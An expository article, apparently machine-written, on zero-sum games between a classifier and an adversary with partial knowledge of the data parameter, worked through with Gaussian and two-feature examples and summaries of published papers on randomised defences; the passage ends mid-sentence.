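# Games between a learner and an adversary who knows only a subspace containing the true parameters

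## The game and what each player knows

Adversarial classification studies prediction against an opponent who changes the data. A learner picks a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to each input, and tries to keep errors low. An adversary tries to cause many errors by altering the inputs, or the distribution they come from, within some limit. The usual example is spam filtering, where an engineer chooses the filter and spammers reword their messages to get past it. Researchers model the contest as a game and usually assume the adversary knows a great deal. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let both players randomise but assume that each knows the other's expected costs and available strategies.

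Suppose the true parameter, a vector θ, determines the distribution of the data, and only the learner knows θ. The adversary has only some information about how θ relates to a k-dimensional linear subspace V. The questions are how the learner should play and how much it benefits from the adversary's limited information.

This problem has no standard name, and related work is spread across several fields. Work on adversarial examples mostly varies what an attacker can change. Work on strategic classification, where people adjust their own features to win a favourable decision, has looked at applicants who only partly know the scoring rule. Game theorists have a general theory of players who lack information. Coding theorists also vary what an adversary knows, and the extra knowledge doesn't always help. In *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026), an adversary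 who fits its noise to the realised input does no better than one who ignores the input.

### Zero-sum games and mixed strategies

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain equals the other's loss. Here the players compete over the error, the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label. A pure strategy is a single choice, such as one classifier or one way of altering the data. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices.

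*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half of the data has the label −1 and sits at the point 0 on a line. The other half has the label +1 and is split equally between the points −1 and 1. The adversary may move each point by at most 1. The learner has two classifiers: f₁ labels a point positive if it is to the left of −1/2, and f₂ labels it positive if it is to the right of 1/2. The adversary moves every positive point to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong, so the learner misclassifies that half of the data whatever it does. The adversary then only has to choose where to send the negative points. The table gives the total error, computed from this set-up.

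| | Adversary moves negative points to −1 | Adversary moves negative points to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner uses f₁ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Learner uses f₂ | 1/2 | 1 |

With pure strategies, the error depends on who moves last. It is 1 if the adversary sees the learner's classifier before moving, and 1/2 if the learner sees the adversary's move first. If the learner instead chooses between f₁ and f₂ by tossing a fair coin, and the adversary moves before the coin lands, the expected error is 3/4 wherever the negative points go. The adversary can also guarantee an expected error of 3/4 by tossing a coin. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

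Von Neumann's minimax theorem generalises this. In any zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, the lowest error that the learner can guarantee by mixing equals the highest error that the adversary can guarantee by mixing:

min over p of max over q of L(p, q) = max over q of min over p of L(p, q),

where p and q are the mixed strategies of the learner and the adversary and L is the expected error. The common number is the value of the game. Meunier and colleagues proved the same equality for infinite families of classifiers and for attacks that move each point anywhere within a fixed distance, provided that the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. In that setting the adversary always has an optimal strategy, while the learner may only be able to come arbitrarily close to one.

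A mixture of classifiers gives each input a probability of each label. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomised classifier as a rule that does this, with an ordinary classifier as the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

### Two running examples

In the Gaussian game, the labels y = +1 and y = −1 are equally likely, and the inputs x of class y follow the normal distribution N(yθ, σ²I). The inputs therefore form two round clouds, centred at θ and −θ. The learner picks a weight vector w of length 1 and predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. The adversary picks a vector δ of length at most ε and shifts the mean of class y by −yδ. If δ points along θ, the shift moves the clouds towards each other.

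The error follows in two steps. After the shift, the inputs of class y have mean y(θ − δ), so y⟨w, x⟩ is normal with mean ⟨w, θ − δ⟩ and standard deviation σ. The learner errs when this quantity is negative, which happens with probability

Φ(−⟨w, θ − δ⟩/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Take ‖θ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and w along θ. Without an attack the error is Φ(−2), about 2.3 per cent. A shift of length 1 along w raises it to Φ(−1), about 15.9 per cent. A shift of the same length at right angles to w leaves it at 2.3 per cent, so an adversary who does not know where to push can waste its whole budget.

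*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) traces the use of this model in robust classification to Schmidt and colleagues (2018). Published analyses usually let the adversary move each input separately after seeing the classifier, which looks like a much stronger attack than shifting the means. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved that even against this attack, a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers as long as ε is below ‖θ‖. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) reached the same optimal error with attacks that translate each class by a constant vector. Restricting the learner to a vector w and the adversary to a vector δ therefore puts neither at a disadvantage when the adversary has full knowledge.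 These proofs do not establish whether that remains true when the adversary knows less.

The learner can do better than chance only if the budget is below ‖θ‖. The two means are 2‖θ‖ apart, and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) states that when the budget is at least half the distance between the means, no classifier can have an error below 1/2, so one that ignores its input does as well as any other.

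The feature game is cruder, an illustration with invented numbers rather than a result from the literature. Two features each predict the label, one with accuracy 0.9 and the other with accuracy 0.8, and the learner relies on one of them. The adversary spoils one feature, which cuts its accuracy to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The payoff is the learner's accuracy, which the learner wants to be high. A learner who relies on the stronger feature gets 0.5 if the adversary spoils that feature and 0.9 if it spoils the other. A learner who relies on the weaker one gets 0.5 or 0.8. Each player's mixed strategy is a single number, the probability of picking the stronger feature. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) describes a game of the same size, in which the defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and a more robust one while the adversary decides whether to attack. The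 most similar published problem is probably the one in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021), where the adversary can corrupt only a limited number of coordinates.

### Three meanings of "knows only a subspace"

*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) defines a game of complete information as one in which every player knows who is playing, what each player can do and each player's payoff from every outcome. Information is incomplete when some player does not know a fact that determines the payoffs. In the Gaussian game that fact is θ, and the learner's private knowledge of θ is called the learner's type.

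The standard treatment goes back to the economist John Harsanyi in 1967 and 1968. Nature draws the types from a probability distribution, the prior, which all players know. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) objects that strategies built on such a prior can be highly exploitable if the true distribution shifts. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) objects that players with little data may not know the distribution and may start from different beliefs about it. *BL-WoLF*, a framework for learning in zero-sum games, uses no prior. A player knows only that the game belongs to some family, and rules out candidates as results come in. Subspace knowledge is closer to this last case. An adversary who knows that θ lies in V knows a family of possible games, but V gives no information about which of them are likely, so any prior over them is an added assumption.

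The phrase "knows only a subspace" can also mean three things. Let θ have three coordinates, and let V be the plane spanned by the first two coordinate axes.

The adversary may know that θ lies in a subspace V without knowing where. If θ = (3, 4, 0) and V is the plane of vectors whose third coordinate is zero, the adversary knows only that θ's third coordinate is zero. It can avoid wasting budget on that coordinate, but it does not know which way to push within the plane. A smaller V helps the adversary. It knows nothing about θ when V is the whole space, but when V is a line it lacks only the length of θ and which of the two directions θ points.

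Or the adversary may know only the projection of θ onto V, the part of θ that lies in V. If θ = (3, 4, 12) and V is the plane of the first two coordinates, it knows the 3 and the 4 but not the 12. A larger V now gives the adversary more information, and if V is the whole space, it knows θ exactly. The same words can therefore describe an adversary that knows more as k grows or one that knows less.

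People who learn from their neighbours can end up knowing only a projection of this kind. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata et al., 2021) models loan applicants who cannot see the bank's linear scoring rule w but can see the features and scores of earlier applicants from their own group. If those features all lie in a subspace, the scores do not depend on the part of w orthogonal to it, so many rules fit the data equally well. The applicants choose the rule with the smallest norm because they do not want to spend effort in directions that may not raise their scores. Their estimate is then the projection of w onto the group's subspace. This is the closest published match to an adversary who knows a projection, but the applicants know a projection of the learner's rule rather than of the data parameter θ, and the game is not zero-sum, since the bank wants the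 applicants to improve. Partial knowledge can also take other forms. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models agents who receive a noisy signal of the whole rule.

Finally, the adversary may know θ = (3, 4, 12) in full but be able to change only the first two coordinates of the data. This limits what it can do but not what it knows. Security researchers routinely separate the two. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describe an attacker by its goal, knowledge and capability, and compare perfect with limited knowledge while holding the goal and budget fixed. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) shows that a learner can achieve almost nothing against an unrestricted adversary, then lists limits on the adversary's knowledge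 and limits on its available moves as separate remedies.

Most of the published results about subspaces concern this confined adversary. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) points out that changes within V are useless if V is at right angles to the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. It also shows that a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, so one per cent of the dimensions gives the attacker about a tenth of it. In the Gaussian game, the confined adversary's best shift reduces ⟨w, θ − δ⟩ by ε times the length of the projection of w onto V. With w along (3, 4, 12), this is 5/13 of the reduction an unconfined adversary could achieve.

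Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the relation on neural networks trained on three image datasets. They confined attacks to random subspaces and found that success depended on the budget and the dimension only through the product ε(k/d)^(1/q), where q depends on how one measures the size of a change. For ordinary Euclidean length the exponent is 1/2, which agrees with the √(k/d) of Dohmatob and colleagues. Success fell sharply only when the dimension of V was below about 10 per cent of d. These results are averages over random subspaces, and attacks within a well-chosen subspace can do more damage. The attacks also used the gradients of the network under attack, so the results show how confinement affects an attacker who knows the classifier and are not evidence about the effect of ignorance.

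A confined adversary and an adversary who knows only the projection are easy to confuse because they can behave the same way. Suppose the learner sets w along θ = (3, 4, 12). A confined adversary who knows θ will shift the data along (3, 4, 0), and an adversary who knows only the projection may well choose the same shift, since they have no other information. But if the learner turns w within V, a confined adversary who sees this will turn the shift δ to match, while the adversary who knows only the projection has no new reason to change it.

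### What the adversary knows about the learner's strategy

The adversary may also know more or less about what the learner is doing. When θ is private, the learner's strategy is a rule that assigns to each possible θ a probability distribution over classifiers. The adversary might know this rule, the distribution the learner is using for the actual θ, or the classifier the learner has drawn. The difference between knowing the rule and knowing the distribution matters only when θ is hidden, because anyone who knows both θ and the rule can work out the distribution.

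In equilibrium analysis, the adversary normally knows the learner's rule, so it can work out what the learner would do for every θ, but not which θ is true. *Private Sequential Learning* (2018) makes this assumption in a related problem, where a learner searches for a hidden number by asking questions. The adversary knows the learner's strategy, including the distribution of its random seed, and sees each question but not the answer. The learner can still conceal the number by using its randomness well.

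The learner concedes more when it reveals its probabilities. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), the adversary chooses each round's case after the learner has announced its distribution over classifiers. If the learner has a secret, this announcement can reveal it. In the feature game, suppose the adversary does not know which feature is stronger. If the learner always favours the stronger one, its probabilities show which one that is before it has drawn anything.

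The drawn classifier usually reveals the most. The obvious rule in the Gaussian game is to set w = θ/‖θ‖. An adversary who initially knows only V, but knows the learner follows this rule, can learn the direction of θ from a single look at w, and lacks only its length. The same holds for any rule that assigns different classifiers to different parameters, since the adversary can invert the rule. The learner can prevent this by using the same w for many values of θ, or by randomising so that each w could have come from many of them, but its classifier then fits the true θ less well.

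In the Gaussian game, that sacrifice is pointless if the adversary sees w before it moves. The error rises with ⟨w, δ⟩, so the best shift is δ = εw whatever θ is. In the feature game, an adversary who sees which feature the learner relies on spoils that feature. The adversary's ignorance of θ therefore protects the learner in these games only while w is hidden.

However, giving the other side more information does not always hurt the learner. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), the adversary sees the learner's probabilities and picks the next person to be classified before the learner draws a classifier. That person then sees the drawn classifier and adjusts to it. Letting people see the classifier allows the learner to make fewer mistakes than the lower bound for a model where people respond to the probabilities alone. But these people want a favourable label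 rather than a high error rate, so the result does not carry over to a zero-sum game.

An adversary may also start without knowing the classifier and try to learn it by sending queries. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) studies this case and lets the learner decline to answer some queries. If the adversary already knows the classifier, the learner does best to decline queries close to the boundary between the classes. If the adversary is still learning, the same policy is the worst possible, because each refusal reveals that the boundary is near. The number of queries needed to locate the boundary to within an error η then grows like log(1/η) instead of 1/η.

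## When a fully informed adversary forces the learner to randomise

Measuring how much the learner gains from the adversary's ignorance requires comparison with the outcome when the adversary knows θ. When both players know θ, the learner needs only one classifier in the Gaussian game but has to randomise in the feature game. The solutions of both games below, and the numerical variations on them, are calculated directly from the definitions and do not come from a published paper.

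### The Gaussian game

Suppose the budget ε is below ‖θ‖. The adversary's best shift against a given w is δ = εw, which lowers ⟨w, θ − δ⟩ to ⟨w, θ⟩ − ε. The learner maximises this value by setting w = θ/‖θ‖. The adversary then shifts the data by δ = εθ/‖θ‖.

The learner has no reason to change w after this attack. The shifted class means are θ − δ = (1 − ε/‖θ‖)θ and its negative, so they are closer together but still lie along θ, and θ/‖θ‖ remains the best direction. These pure strategies therefore form an equilibrium with error

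Φ(−(‖θ‖ − ε)/σ).

With ‖θ‖ = 2 and ε = σ = 1, the error is Φ(−1) = 0.159, against 0.023 with no attack. Randomising cannot lower it, because every w has an error of at least 0.159 against this shift, and so does every mixture of them. The learner could also publish w without changing the error.

The budget may differ between directions. Let the adversary choose δ from any closed, bounded and convex set D that does not contain θ, and let δ* be the point of D closest to θ. The learner sets w along θ − δ*, which is the best direction against δ*. The adversary cannot improve on δ* against this w. If some other point of D had a larger inner product with w, moving δ a little from δ* towards that point would bring it closer to θ, which is impossible because δ* is already the closest point.

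This also solves the game against an adversary who knows θ but can change only some coordinates. Suppose θ = (3, 4, 12), σ = 10 and the adversary has a budget of 5 that it can spend only on the first two coordinates. The closest available shift to θ is (3, 4, 0), which removes the signal in those coordinates. The learner still doesn't need to randomise. Its best reply is w = (0, 0, 1), which ignores those coordinates and has an error of Φ(−1.2), or 11.5 per cent. If the learner had kept w along θ, the adversary could have raised the error to 13.4 per cent.

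When ε exceeds ‖θ‖, the learner cannot do better than chance, because the adversary can set δ = θ and make the two clouds coincide. Any single w does worse than chance against the best attack on it, since the shift εw makes ⟨w, θ − δ⟩ negative. The learner can bring its expected error back to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin between w and −w, because their errors add up to 1 under any shift. Randomising would be unnecessary if the learner were allowed to use a classifier that ignores its input.

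### The feature game

The table shows the learner's accuracy in the feature game.

| | Adversary spoils the stronger feature | Adversary spoils the weaker feature |
|---|---|---|
| Learner relies on the stronger feature | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Learner relies on the weaker feature | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A learner who always relies on the same feature can guarantee an accuracy of only 0.5, because the adversary spoils that feature. If the learner instead relies on the stronger feature with probability p and the weaker one otherwise, its expected accuracy is 0.8 − 0.3p when the adversary spoils the stronger feature and 0.5 + 0.4p when the adversary spoils the weaker one. Raising p lowers the first number and raises the second, so the learner's guarantee is highest where they are equal, at p = 3/7, which gives an accuracy of 47/70, or about 0.671. The adversary can keep the learner's expected accuracy from exceeding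 this value by spoiling the stronger feature with probability 4/7 and the weaker one otherwise.

The learner uses its better feature less than half the time because spoiling that feature does more damage. When the learner relies on the better feature, spoiling it lowers accuracy by 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the weaker feature. The learner uses the better feature less often so that both attacks do the same expected damage. In general, if the two features beat a coin toss by a and b, the learner relies on the first with probability b/(a + b) and its accuracy is 1/2 + ab/(a + b).

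Here secrecy is valuable. If the adversary saw which feature the learner had drawn, accuracy would fall from 0.671 to 0.5.

A pure equilibrium requires a learner's choice that is still a best reply to an attack it provokes. The Gaussian game has such a choice, because the attack weakens the signal along θ but θ remains the best direction. In the feature game, the attack makes the chosen feature worse than the other one, so the learner wants to switch, the adversary wants to follow, and no pair of single choices is stable. If an attack lowered a feature's accuracy by only 0.05, the stronger feature would fall from 0.9 to 0.85, still above the weaker feature's 0.8, and the learner would always use it. The learner needs to mix only when an attack lowers the stronger feature's accuracy by more than 0.1.

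### Attacks that cost the adversary something

Neither game penalises the adversary for attacking. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a game that does. The learner can use the sign of any continuous function as its classifier, and the adversary can move each input separately by at most ε. The paper notes that without a penalty, two Gaussian classes on a line give a pure equilibrium much like the one above. The adversary pushes every point towards the boundary, including those already misclassified and those too far away to cross, and the boundary remains optimal.

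Pinot and colleagues considered this equilibrium pathological because a real attacker would not make pointless changes. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the adversary's payoff, equal to a number λ between 0 and 1 times either the share of points moved or the average distance moved. They proved that the game has no pure equilibrium with either penalty, however small λ is.

If the adversary is penalised for the share of points it moves, it moves only those it can push across the boundary. All the positive points near the boundary cross it, so only negative points remain in the strip they left. The learner's best reply is to relabel the strip, which creates new boundaries for the adversary to attack.

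The Gaussian game on a line shows how widely the error can swing as the learner and adversary respond to each other. The class means are 2 and −2, with σ = ε = 1 and the boundary at 0. The adversary moves the positive points between 0 and 1 to the left of the boundary and the negative points between −1 and 0 to the right. This moves only 13.6 per cent of the data but raises the error to 15.9 per cent, the same as if the adversary had shifted every point. The strip from 0 to 1 now contains only negative points, and the strip from −1 to 0 only positive ones. If the learner swaps the labels of the two strips, the error drops to about 0.1 per cent. The adversary can then attack the new boundaries at 1 and −1. The error rises to 50 per cent, because every positive point below 2 and every negative point above −2 either starts in a region with the wrong label or can reach one.

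Pinot and colleagues also proved that the learner can improve on any single classifier h₁ in this setting by mixing it with h₂, the learner's best reply to the best penalised attack on h₁. A mixture that uses h₁ most of the time and h₂ occasionally has a lower worst-case score (the error minus the adversary's penalty) than h₁ alone. When the penalty is on the share of points moved, the weight on h₁ must be above both λ and 1 − λ.

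In the example on the line, h₁ has its boundary at 0 and h₂ swaps the labels of the two strips. The table shows the results for λ = 1/2 and a mixture that uses h₁ 90 per cent of the time.

| | Score when moving points carries a penalty | Error when attacks are free |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| 90% h₁, 10% h₂ | 7.5% | 17.9% |

The mixture is better against the penalised adversary but worse against the unpenalised one. For the penalised adversary, moving a point from beyond 1 into the strip is not worthwhile, because it causes an error only 10 per cent of the time. The unpenalised adversary moves those points as well. The claim that a randomised classifier can beat any deterministic one therefore depends on the penalty. It fails in the Gaussian game without a penalty, where the single classifier θ/‖θ‖ is optimal.

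The penalty also makes seeing the classifier more useful to the adversary. Pinot and colleagues showed that, when both players are restricted to pure strategies, an attack designed to work against any classifier is always weaker than one designed for the classifier in use. In the Gaussian game without this penalty, the same shift along θ is optimal whether or not the adversary sees the classifier.

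### Which classifiers are available

Whether the learner has to randomise also depends on which classifiers it can choose from. In the one-dimensional example of Meunier and colleagues, where tossing a coin between f₁ and f₂ gives an error of 3/4, neither classifier remains the learner's best choice once the adversary has replied to it. If the learner uses f₁, for example, the adversary moves the negative points to −1, and f₂ then becomes the better choice.

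However, a classifier that labels every input negative would do better than the coin. It misclassifies only the positive half of the data, so its error is 1/2 whatever the adversary does. No classifier can improve on this, because the adversary can move every positive point to 0, where the negative points already are, and the inputs then carry no information about the labels. The learner has to randomise in this example only because it must choose between f₁ and f₂. The same was true of the Gaussian game with a budget above ‖θ‖.

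Meunier and colleagues identify two situations in which a single classifier is enough. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class makes no errors under any attack. A single classifier also does as well as a randomised one, at least to within an arbitrarily small margin, when the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the set of parameters is convex. This second result is of limited use because earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack. As of 2021, there was no known general condition that determines when randomising is necessary.

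A mixed equilibrium, or at least an approximate one, exists under much weaker conditions. For continuity, the minimax result of Meunier and colleagues requires only that, when a sequence of inputs converges, the loss at its limit is at least as high as the limit of the losses along the sequence. The error rate satisfies this if an input on the decision boundary counts as an error and the classifier's score varies continuously with the input.

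The learner can reach the value of the game exactly, instead of only approaching it, if the set of classifiers is finite. With infinitely many classifiers, the learner can still do so if the parameters form a compact set and the loss at a limiting parameter never exceeds the limit of the losses at the parameters approaching it. The error rate can violate this last condition, because a classifier whose boundary passes through a point gets that point wrong, while classifiers arbitrarily close to it may get the point right.

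### Computing and testing mixtures

With a finite list of classifiers, the learner can find its optimal probabilities step by step. Meunier and colleagues start with equal weights. In each round, they compute the best attack on the current mixture and take weight away from the classifiers that do worst against it. With L classifiers and T rounds, the best mixture found is within a multiple of √(L/T) of the optimum, plus an error that depends on how well the procedure finds the attacks. Computing the best attack is NP-hard even for a mixture of linear classifiers, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

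This makes experimental results hard to interpret, because a test measures a mixture's accuracy only against the attacks that researchers tried, and a better attack might lower it. Pinot and colleagues compared a mixture of two neural networks with a single network trained on attacked images, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under a standard gradient attack adapted to the mixture, the mixture was 55 per cent accurate and the single network 42 per cent. On unaltered images the mixture was slightly less accurate, at 80 per cent against 83. They note that their method offers no guarantee against stronger attacks.

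A year later, Meunier and colleagues found a much smaller advantage on the same images. Their mixtures beat a single network by a little over one percentage point, while training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The two studies used different networks and attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable. Meunier and colleagues also kept the better of two training runs for each mixture and cautioned that precise conclusions were difficult to draw. The theorems show that mixing can help, but how much it helps in practice is unclear from these experiments.

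More recent work has focused on finding the equilibrium. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a method that adjusts both the networks in the mixture and the weight given to each, while the adversary draws its attacks at random. They proved that an idealised version, which updates continuously instead of in steps, converges to a mixed equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, where T is the running time. The guarantee covers classifiers with continuous parameters, for which Meunier and colleagues had only a heuristic. Xie and colleagues rely on the two earlier papers for the case for randomising. Their method makes optimal mixtures easier to compute but does not establish when the learner needs one.

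### Choosing between two classifiers or several attributes

Sometimes the learner has a few trained classifiers and has to decide how often to use each. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, analysed this problem for two classifiers and an adversary who watches their decisions. They first showed that if the learner can learn a single classifier efficiently from data, the adversary can efficiently reconstruct it as closely as it likes from examples of its output. Randomising between two classifiers makes this reconstruction imperfect, because no single classifier reproduces both classifiers' decisions.

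In a targeted attack, the adversary looks for one input that the learner will misclassify. Vorobeychik and Li assume that it picks one of the two classifiers and finds an input that fools it. The attack always succeeds if the learner is using that classifier. If the learner is using the other one, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. When the learner uses the first classifier with probability p, its error is therefore

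1 − Δ + pΔ if the adversary targets the first classifier, and
1 − pΔ if the adversary targets the second.

The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 1 − Δ/2. The learner should therefore toss a fair coin even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other, because the adversary supplies the input and accuracy on ordinary inputs does not enter the calculation. In the feature game, the probabilities were unequal because the accuracy of the unspoiled feature still mattered.

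Accurate classifiers can make the learner more vulnerable. Two classifiers with error rates of 5 and 10 per cent disagree on at most 15 per cent of inputs, so the targeted attack succeeds at least 92.5 per cent of the time. Less accurate classifiers could disagree more and so resist the attack better. Vorobeychik and Li treat this result as a sign of the limits of considering only targeted attacks, not as a reason to use bad classifiers. In their tests on the Enron emails, randomising between two classifiers trained on different features made reconstruction harder. The benefit faded as the training data grew, probably because the classifiers became more alike.

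An indiscriminate attack corrupts many inputs at once. In the simplest version, it causes an error on a share f of the inputs, whichever classifier the learner is using. A classifier with ordinary error e then has a total error of e + f(1 − e), which is always lower for the more accurate classifier, so the learner should not randomise. The one exception is when the adversary attacks whichever classifier it thinks the learner uses most. The learner may then use the less accurate classifier half of the time to draw the attack towards a classifier that is harder to damage. Vorobeychik and Li expect this to matter rarely. Their advice assumes that the learner knows which kind of attack to expect, but the learner may not know this.

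The feature game extends to more than two features. Farchi, Shehory and Barash (2019), in *Defending via strategic ML selection*, divide the attributes of a dataset into groups whose members carry similar information. The learner picks one attribute from each group to learn from, the adversary picks one from each to corrupt, and the learner loses 1 for every match. If all attributes in a group are equally useful, both players choose uniformly at random in equilibrium. The learner's expected loss is the sum of 1/n over the groups, where n is the number of attributes in the group. The learner therefore loses 1 on average with two groups of two attributes, but 0.2 with two groups of ten, because the adversary is less likely to guess the learner's choice in a larger group.

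To check that interchangeable attributes exist, Farchi and colleagues took 1,000 pictures of clothing, each with 784 pixels, divided the pixels into groups and trained a classifier on one random pixel from each group. With 250 to 300 groups, which averaged only about three pixels each, the accuracy was about 77 per cent, close to the 78.6 per cent for all the pixels.

If attributes differ in quality, the learner's probabilities are unequal, as in the feature game, and standard methods for zero-sum games can compute them. But the number of pure strategies is the product of the group sizes, so ten groups of five attributes give almost ten million. Farchi and colleagues assume throughout that the adversary knows which attributes are available. They suggest that an adversary without this knowledge would have to guess, and leave that case for later work.

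### Randomised prediction games

Most of these results assume a zero-sum game, but a spammer's gain may not equal the filter's loss. In the randomised prediction games of Rota Bulò and colleagues, each player has its own objective, which combines a prediction loss with a penalty on its strategy. The adversary's penalty represents the effort of altering the data. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution, such as its centre and spread, and then draws its classifier or altered data from that distribution.

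The minimax theorem does not apply outside zero-sum games, and an equilibrium may not exist. Rota Bulò and colleagues show that one exists if the available parameters form a compact and convex set, the expected costs are continuous, and each player's cost is quasi-convex in its own parameters. Quasi-convexity means that the choices costing no more than any given amount form a convex set. To guarantee that the equilibrium is unique, they also require, in effect, that each player's cost curve strongly enough in its own parameters to outweigh the influence of the other player's choice. The penalties on the strategies help provide this curvature.

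Rota Bulò and colleagues allow costs that Meunier and colleagues do not, but restrict the players to particular families of distributions. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malware, their classifiers balanced detecting attacks against avoiding false alarms better than earlier secure classifiers did, even when facing attacks they were not designed for.

### A gradient attack against randomised smoothing

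The learner can also keep its classifier fixed and randomly alter the inputs before classifying them, a defence known as randomised smoothing. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found an equilibrium between this defence and the fast gradient method, an attack that moves each input by ε in the direction that most quickly reduces the classifier's margin. The learner adds a vector v of length at most ε to each attacked input. It must use the same v, or draw v from the same distribution, for every input because it does not know an attacked input's original label.

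The proof assumes that the decision boundary is flat near the data, so that the classifier behaves like a linear function within 2ε of each input. The learner's vector v then changes the margin by the same amount whatever the attack, and the fast gradient method is therefore the adversary's best reply to every defence. The learner only has to maximise the share of the data that v protects against this method. In equilibrium, the learner chooses at random among all the vectors that achieve this maximum.

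Pal and Vidal observe that this defence, despite its name, does not have to be random, because using any one of the best vectors every time works equally well. The adversary has the same best attack whatever the learner does, so the learner gains nothing by randomising. The learner should fit v to the classifier and the data, whereas the usual form of smoothing draws it from a distribution that treats all directions alike.

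Pal and Vidal tested the defence on every pair of digits from MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals. By their approximate measure, it raised average accuracy from 53.3 to 71.2 per cent under the fast gradient attack, and from 71.9 to 94.0 per cent under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps. The fast gradient attack is the equilibrium attack, and it was more damaging with or without the defence, as the theory predicts.

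Pal and Vidal assume that both players know the full data distribution, but only the learner's strategy uses it. The learner needs the distribution to find the v that protects the most data. With n samples, it can estimate the share of data protected with an error of order √(log n/n). The adversary needs only the classifier's value and gradient at the input it is attacking, so an adversary who knew the classifier but nothing about the distribution could attack just as well in this game.

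## When the adversary knows the subspace but not the direction within it

If the adversary knows only that θ lies in a k-dimensional subspace V, its best shift depends on which values of θ it considers likely.

### Harsanyi's method

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) begins with the infinite regress of beliefs that arises in any such game. The adversary needs a belief about θ. The learner's best choice depends on what the adversary believes, so the learner needs a belief about that belief, the adversary needs a belief about the learner's belief, and so on.

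Harsanyi avoided the regress by having nature draw the players' types in a lottery whose probabilities everyone knows. The players then know all the rules but not the full outcome of nature's move, so ordinary game theory applies.

In this game, θ is drawn at random from a prior over V, and the learner has a rule for each possible θ. The adversary has no private information, so its strategy is a single distribution over shifts. The payoff is the error averaged over the prior and any randomisation by the players.

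A rule also covers values of θ that nature did not draw. Harsanyi credits the economist Reinhard Selten with a way to picture this, in which each θ has its own learner. Every learner chooses a classifier, and the lottery then selects one learner to play. Against a given adversary, the rule is optimal if each learner does as well as it can, so we can work out the rule one θ at a time.

If there are finitely many types, classifiers and attacks, a linear program solves the zero-sum game. The adversary chooses its attack probabilities to maximise the lowest error each type of learner can achieve, averaged over the prior. Games that are not zero-sum can be much harder. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) studies repeated games in which one player knows its type and the other knows only the prior. It proves that the most the uninformed player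 can obtain by committing to a fixed strategy is, in general, computationally hard even to approximate.

The method assumes that the learner knows the adversary's prior. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, Harsanyi showed that if a single lottery can account for all the players' beliefs, it is essentially unique. Such a lottery always exists here because only the learner has private information, but the learner still has to know it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) doubt such assumptions in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. An adversary may also have no prior, which requires a different solution.

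### The Gaussian game with a hidden direction

Suppose the adversary knows the length of θ and considers every direction in V equally likely, so that the prior is uniform on a sphere. As before, assume ε < ‖θ‖. The solution below and the other calculations for the two running examples in this section come directly from the definitions, not from a published paper.

In equilibrium, the learner still sets w = θ/‖θ‖ and does not randomise. The adversary uses its whole budget on a shift within V, in a direction chosen uniformly at random.

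The adversary cannot improve on this because it knows the learner's rule but not θ, so to the adversary w is a random unit vector in V. A shift of length ε in V lowers ⟨w, θ − δ⟩ by εu, where u is the inner product of w with the direction of the shift. Whichever direction the adversary picks, u is distributed like one coordinate of a random unit vector in k dimensions, so all directions in V are equally good. The adversary does best to use its full budget, because a shift in the right direction raises the error by more than an equal shift in the wrong direction lowers it, and the difference grows with the length of the shift. Any component of the shift orthogonal to V has no effect.

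The learner cannot improve either. When the shift is equally likely to point anywhere in V, ⟨w, δ⟩ has the same distribution for every w in V, so turning w within V does not help the learner avoid the attack. The learner's best choice in V is therefore to point w along θ, which makes ⟨w, θ⟩ as large as possible. Pointing w partly out of V would shrink the signal and the attack by the same factor, which would raise the error because the signal is larger than the attack.

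The resulting error is the mean, over u, of

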